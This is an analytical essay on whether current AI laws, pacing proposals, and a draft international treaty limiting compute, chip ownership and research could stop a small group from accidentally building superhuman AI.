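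Bostrom's general remedy for technology that makes mass destruction easy is to monitor everyone. In what he calls the High-tech Panopticon, each person wears a neck tag fitted with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. If the system cost $140 per person a year, the total would be less than 1% of world output. Every country would have to take part, so he thinks the world would also need strong global governance.

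Bostrom acknowledges that the harms could be very great. Despots could use such a system to prevent rebellion, majorities could use it to impose their beliefs, and people might become guarded and conventional. If a bad ideology captured a world government, there might be no other system left to show people a better way. Bostrom gives no overall verdict. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) is sceptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

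Even an officer watching through the Panopticon might miss an accident with AI. The officer could recognise someone assembling a bomb, but training a dangerous model looks just like training a harmless one. The officer would need to tell them apart before anyone knew what the training would produce. Lawmakers have mostly settled for measuring how much computation training uses.

### Laws for large developers

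California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers who train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act uses the same two thresholds and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law for large frontier developers, also takes effect then and will require annual independent audits from 2028. The European Union's AI Act has a lower compute threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, and the developer must then assess and reduce the risks.

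Eight H100s would need a thousand years to reach the American threshold and a hundred to reach the European one. European regulators also treat 10^23 FLOP, which the eight chips would reach in a year, as a sign that a model is general-purpose. But the duties at that level are mostly to document the model, respect copyright and summarise the training data.

A small group could cross the EU AI Act's compute threshold by renting a thousand H100s for a year, which would cost about $17.5 million. But the Act mainly covers models that developers put on the European market, so it would have little power over a group elsewhere that had released nothing. Richard Socher's company Recursive, which has $650 million, could pass California's compute threshold in one very large training run and still avoid the heaviest duties because its revenue is too low.

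The laws are weakest against a group that improves a model someone else has trained, which is probably the most likely way for a small group to take the lead. California counts only the compute that the developer itself uses or plans to use. In Europe, people who modify a model generally take on its developer's duties only if they use at least a third as much compute as the original training did.

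These are sensible choices for laws about large companies, which have the strongest models and have caused the known incidents. A lower threshold would burden thousands of universities and start-ups. But these choices also mean that the laws offer almost no protection against a small group creating superhuman AI by accident.

### Slowing the leaders

Proposals to slow AI down also focus on the leading companies. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Such tools could be very useful for pacing a known company with known data centres. They would reach a small group only if they worked on every machine that can run a research agent, and a machine with eight H100s can already run a strong open-weight model.

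*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves its successors, and a slower pace for frontier AI generally. *AI: Dario's "Pacing 2.0"* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait and delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the rules would apply to all frontier AI companies and that Amodei's proposals have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

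A wait of two or three months would affect a company whose models already lead a quarter of its research, but not someone training a new kind of learner from scratch, who has no earlier model to hold back. Slowing only the leaders also gives everyone else time to catch up, although groups that depend on renting or copying the leaders' models would slow down too.

Amodei thinks stopping or pausing AI is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He expects carefully built AI to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. His plan therefore depends more on defence than on rules to protect against a small group. Whether that would work depends on how far the group's system is ahead of the defenders'.

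### A treaty that reaches down to sixteen chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants limits that would reach much smaller projects. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) sets out a draft treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until people know how to build it safely.

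The draft is meant to prevent accidents as well as deliberate projects. Scher and colleagues cite the international ban on blinding laser weapons as a precedent for acting early, but point out that the ban doesn't cover making such a weapon by accident. Because nobody knows where the point of no return is for AI, they want countries to forbid work that materially advances towards superintelligence, not just the final step. Inspectors would also assume that anyone who broke the training limits without permission was trying to build superintelligence, so a group couldn't excuse itself by saying it had meant to make something else.

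The main limits are:

- **Training above 10^24 FLOP:** illegal, apart from special exceptions.
- **Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP:** legal only with methods on an approved list, and only after American and Chinese inspectors on the site have agreed in writing.
- **Training below 10^22 FLOP:** no approval needed.
- **Further training of models that already exist:** illegal above 10^23 FLOP.
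- **More than 16 connected H100s, or their equivalent:** legal only in registered buildings that inspectors monitor.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many. Assuming the chips run 8-bit arithmetic at half their rated speed, Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen would reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years. Someone with unregistered chips could therefore easily pass the lower limit, but reaching the upper one would be impractical.

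The number eight comes from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the treaty on the book's website, has the same training limits and notes that its sixteen-chip limit is twice what the book calls clearly safe. Another page on the site, *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, defends a limit of about eight by arguing that setting it too low would hamper a few interesting projects, while setting it too high would kill everyone. The November draft would let the treaty's technical body lower the limit from sixteen to eight if necessary.

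Four projects show how differently the rules would apply:

| Project | Training compute (FLOP) | California and New York | EU systemic-risk rules | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten H100s for two weeks, Byrnes's guess for a brain-like AI | 5 × 10^21 | Not covered | Not covered | No approval needed for the run or the chips |
| Eight H100s for a year | 10^23 | Not covered | Not covered | The run needs approval, but nobody monitors the chips |
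| A thousand H100s for a year | just over 10^25 | Not covered | Covered, if the group puts the model on the European market | Illegal, and inspectors monitor the chips |
| GPT-6 Astra | nearly 10^27 | Covered | Covered | Illegal, and inspectors monitor the chips |

Under the yardstick's slower assumptions, eight H100s reach 10^22 FLOP in about five weeks. The owners would break the treaty if they continued past that point without approval, but inspectors would have no particular reason to visit them. Reaching 10^24 would take ten years. The owners could also spend nearly a year training a downloaded model further before reaching the 10^23 limit, though the largest models need more memory to train than the machine has.

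The treaty would constrain a small group much more if it rented its chips. A thousand rented H100s would be in a building that inspectors already watched, whoever was paying for them. People who owned slightly too many chips might have to move them to such a building and use them remotely. Bostrom suggests a similar arrangement for biology, in which a few closely monitored companies would make DNA to order so that nobody else needed to own a synthesis machine.

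Finding unregistered chips would be harder. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect it to be quite difficult below 100. They set the limit at sixteen partly because a lower one would be even harder to enforce.

Byrnes's guess at the hardware a brain-like AI would need is within the treaty's limits on both chips and unmonitored training. If he is right, only the treaty's limits on research could stop a project to build one.

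### Why the draft restricts research

Scher and colleagues admit better methods would weaken the treaty. They assume the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. The largest safe number of unmonitored chips would then fall from sixteen to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. Small experiments suggest a factor of 1.5 instead, and at that rate the number would take nearly seven years to fall to one. Eventually, ordinary home computers would become dangerous. They doubt anyone could monitor those, and don't think it would be right to try.

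A sudden advance would be worse, because inspectors might have no warning. They cite an estimate that the Transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of progress at the usual rate. They also say the treaty would fail if a different kind of AI succeeded and needed far less computation, which is what Byrnes expects. Stopping the training of new language models would not be enough either, because people could study existing ones and learn how to build something more efficient, as the page on individual chip ownership acknowledges.

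They therefore propose to restrict research on better training methods, on training spread across many small sites, and on faster or more efficient chips. People couldn't publish, fund or teach the prohibited parts of this research. The restrictions could later cover brain-inspired AI. Work on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted as long as it didn't advance AI's general ability.

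They argue that this could work because few people have the necessary skills. They count about 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. Governments could interview these people, keep track of where they work, pay them to do something else and reward whistleblowers. In the 1990s, an international centre gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work for similar reasons.

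The number is reassuring only if the next big idea comes from the same people. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and by the same estimates millions or tens of millions know at least the technical basics of AI. Someone looking for the brain's learning method might be a neuroscientist who isn't on any list.

### Byrnes on regulation

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes says he would prefer superhuman AI to arrive later, but doubts that present efforts to delay or regulate it will help much. He thinks tens of thousands of groups could train a brain-like AI once the method is known, so governments would gain only a little from knowing where every giant data centre is and what it is running.

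Byrnes calls regulating the toy-model research before that point "a hell of an ask" and thinks it so unlikely that discussing it is a waste of time. He also fears that campaigns against language models will help the researchers who do this work, because they can say they dislike language models too. Many already describe their work in terms that sound like safety, such as "controllability" and "robustness". They are sincere, which would make it harder for officials to see the danger.

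He concludes that people must work out alignment and safe ways to test a brain-like AI while it still looks irrelevant, because they would have at most two years once it no longer does. A leading group that kept its method secret could use its lead to test more carefully, but he thinks this would add months at best. Tests would also be less reliable than for language models, because a system that keeps learning might fail a test today and work out the answer next week. Researchers can at least study brains now, as he does.

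His conclusion would hold even if regulation worked, because a perfect treaty would only provide time, and people would still have to solve the problem. But his pessimism about rules depends on his low estimate of the hardware needed. If the first brain-like AI needs thousands of chips, as an inefficient first version well might, far fewer groups will be able to build it, and inspectors will know where most of them are.

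### Holding research and chips still

A common argument is that superhuman AI will eventually run on a laptop, so governments will have to choose between disaster and watching everyone's computer. Supporters of a halt reply that this assumes chips and methods will keep improving, which happens only if people keep working on them. Governments that saw the danger coming could stop that work years before laptops became dangerous. They could also require expensive AI chips to run only programs that an authority had approved and digitally signed. Phones and game consoles already work roughly this way, and few owners mind.

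Chip progress is probably the easier of the two to stop. Scher and colleagues point out that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the most advanced chip-printing machines, and that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. A country without access to either would need many years to build its own chip industry. Under the draft, the coalition could cap annual chip production but would not destroy existing chips. Destroying them might lengthen the time a defector needed to a decade or more, but it would also deprive people of safe uses.

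Requiring signed programs is only a partial solution. A signature shows that somebody approved a program, but the approver still has to judge what an unfamiliar learning method will turn into. People also use fast chips for graphics, engineering and science, so the rule would affect many owners who have nothing to do with AI. People who dislike locked phones can now buy an open computer, but they might not be able to if the law required the lock.

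Research is harder to stop, and the nuclear precedent is mixed. Physicists have studied ways to enrich uranium with lasers since the 1970s. Governments would quickly take an interest in anyone building a laser enrichment plant, but they generally leave the underlying research on lasers alone. Similar treatment of AI would discourage large investments and the last stages of engineering. That would be a serious obstacle if superhuman AI takes an industrial effort, but only a slight one if Byrnes is right that the last stages need no more than 30 person-years, because most of the danger would then come from the basic research.

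Restricting chips but not research could make a discovery by a small group more likely, because researchers would have more reason to look for methods that need less hardware. But they would also have fewer chips for experiments, which would slow them down, and nobody knows which effect would be larger.

A research ban would also interfere with free speech more than any limit on chips would. Scher and colleagues cite the American doctrine that some nuclear information is "born secret", even if a private citizen works it out alone. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an account of how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the doctrine is constitutional. Scher and colleagues also mention that American arms-export rules restricted encryption until 1996. That precedent is discouraging for a research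 ban, because strong encryption software was already spreading on the internet in 1991 despite the rules.

They accept that governments could abuse a system that tracks chips and researchers, and suggest narrow powers, transparency and multinational control as safeguards. They mainly reply that the present course is worse, since an aligned superintelligence might leave power with the one to ten people who controlled it. This argument is strong for anyone who expects superintelligence soon. People who think it is far off would be accepting definite intrusions now to prevent something that may not happen for decades, and the intrusions would have to grow if methods kept improving in secret.

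The treaty also needs nearly every country to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would gain perhaps a couple of years. They would put pressure on countries that stayed outside, starting with diplomacy and sanctions and moving to sabotage or other disruption if those failed. They say the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist. Sanctions might not help with a small group anyway, because its own government might not know the group existed.

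One modest provision is better suited to accidents than most of the others. Each country would set up a secure way for researchers to report and contain discoveries they hadn't meant to make. People who stumble on a dangerous method have no plan to evade inspectors, and many would probably be glad to have someone to call. At present they might post the method online, as researchers normally do with a surprising result. A reporting office would cost little, require no treaty, and restrict nobody's freedom by itself. But it can help only if researchers realise what they have found.
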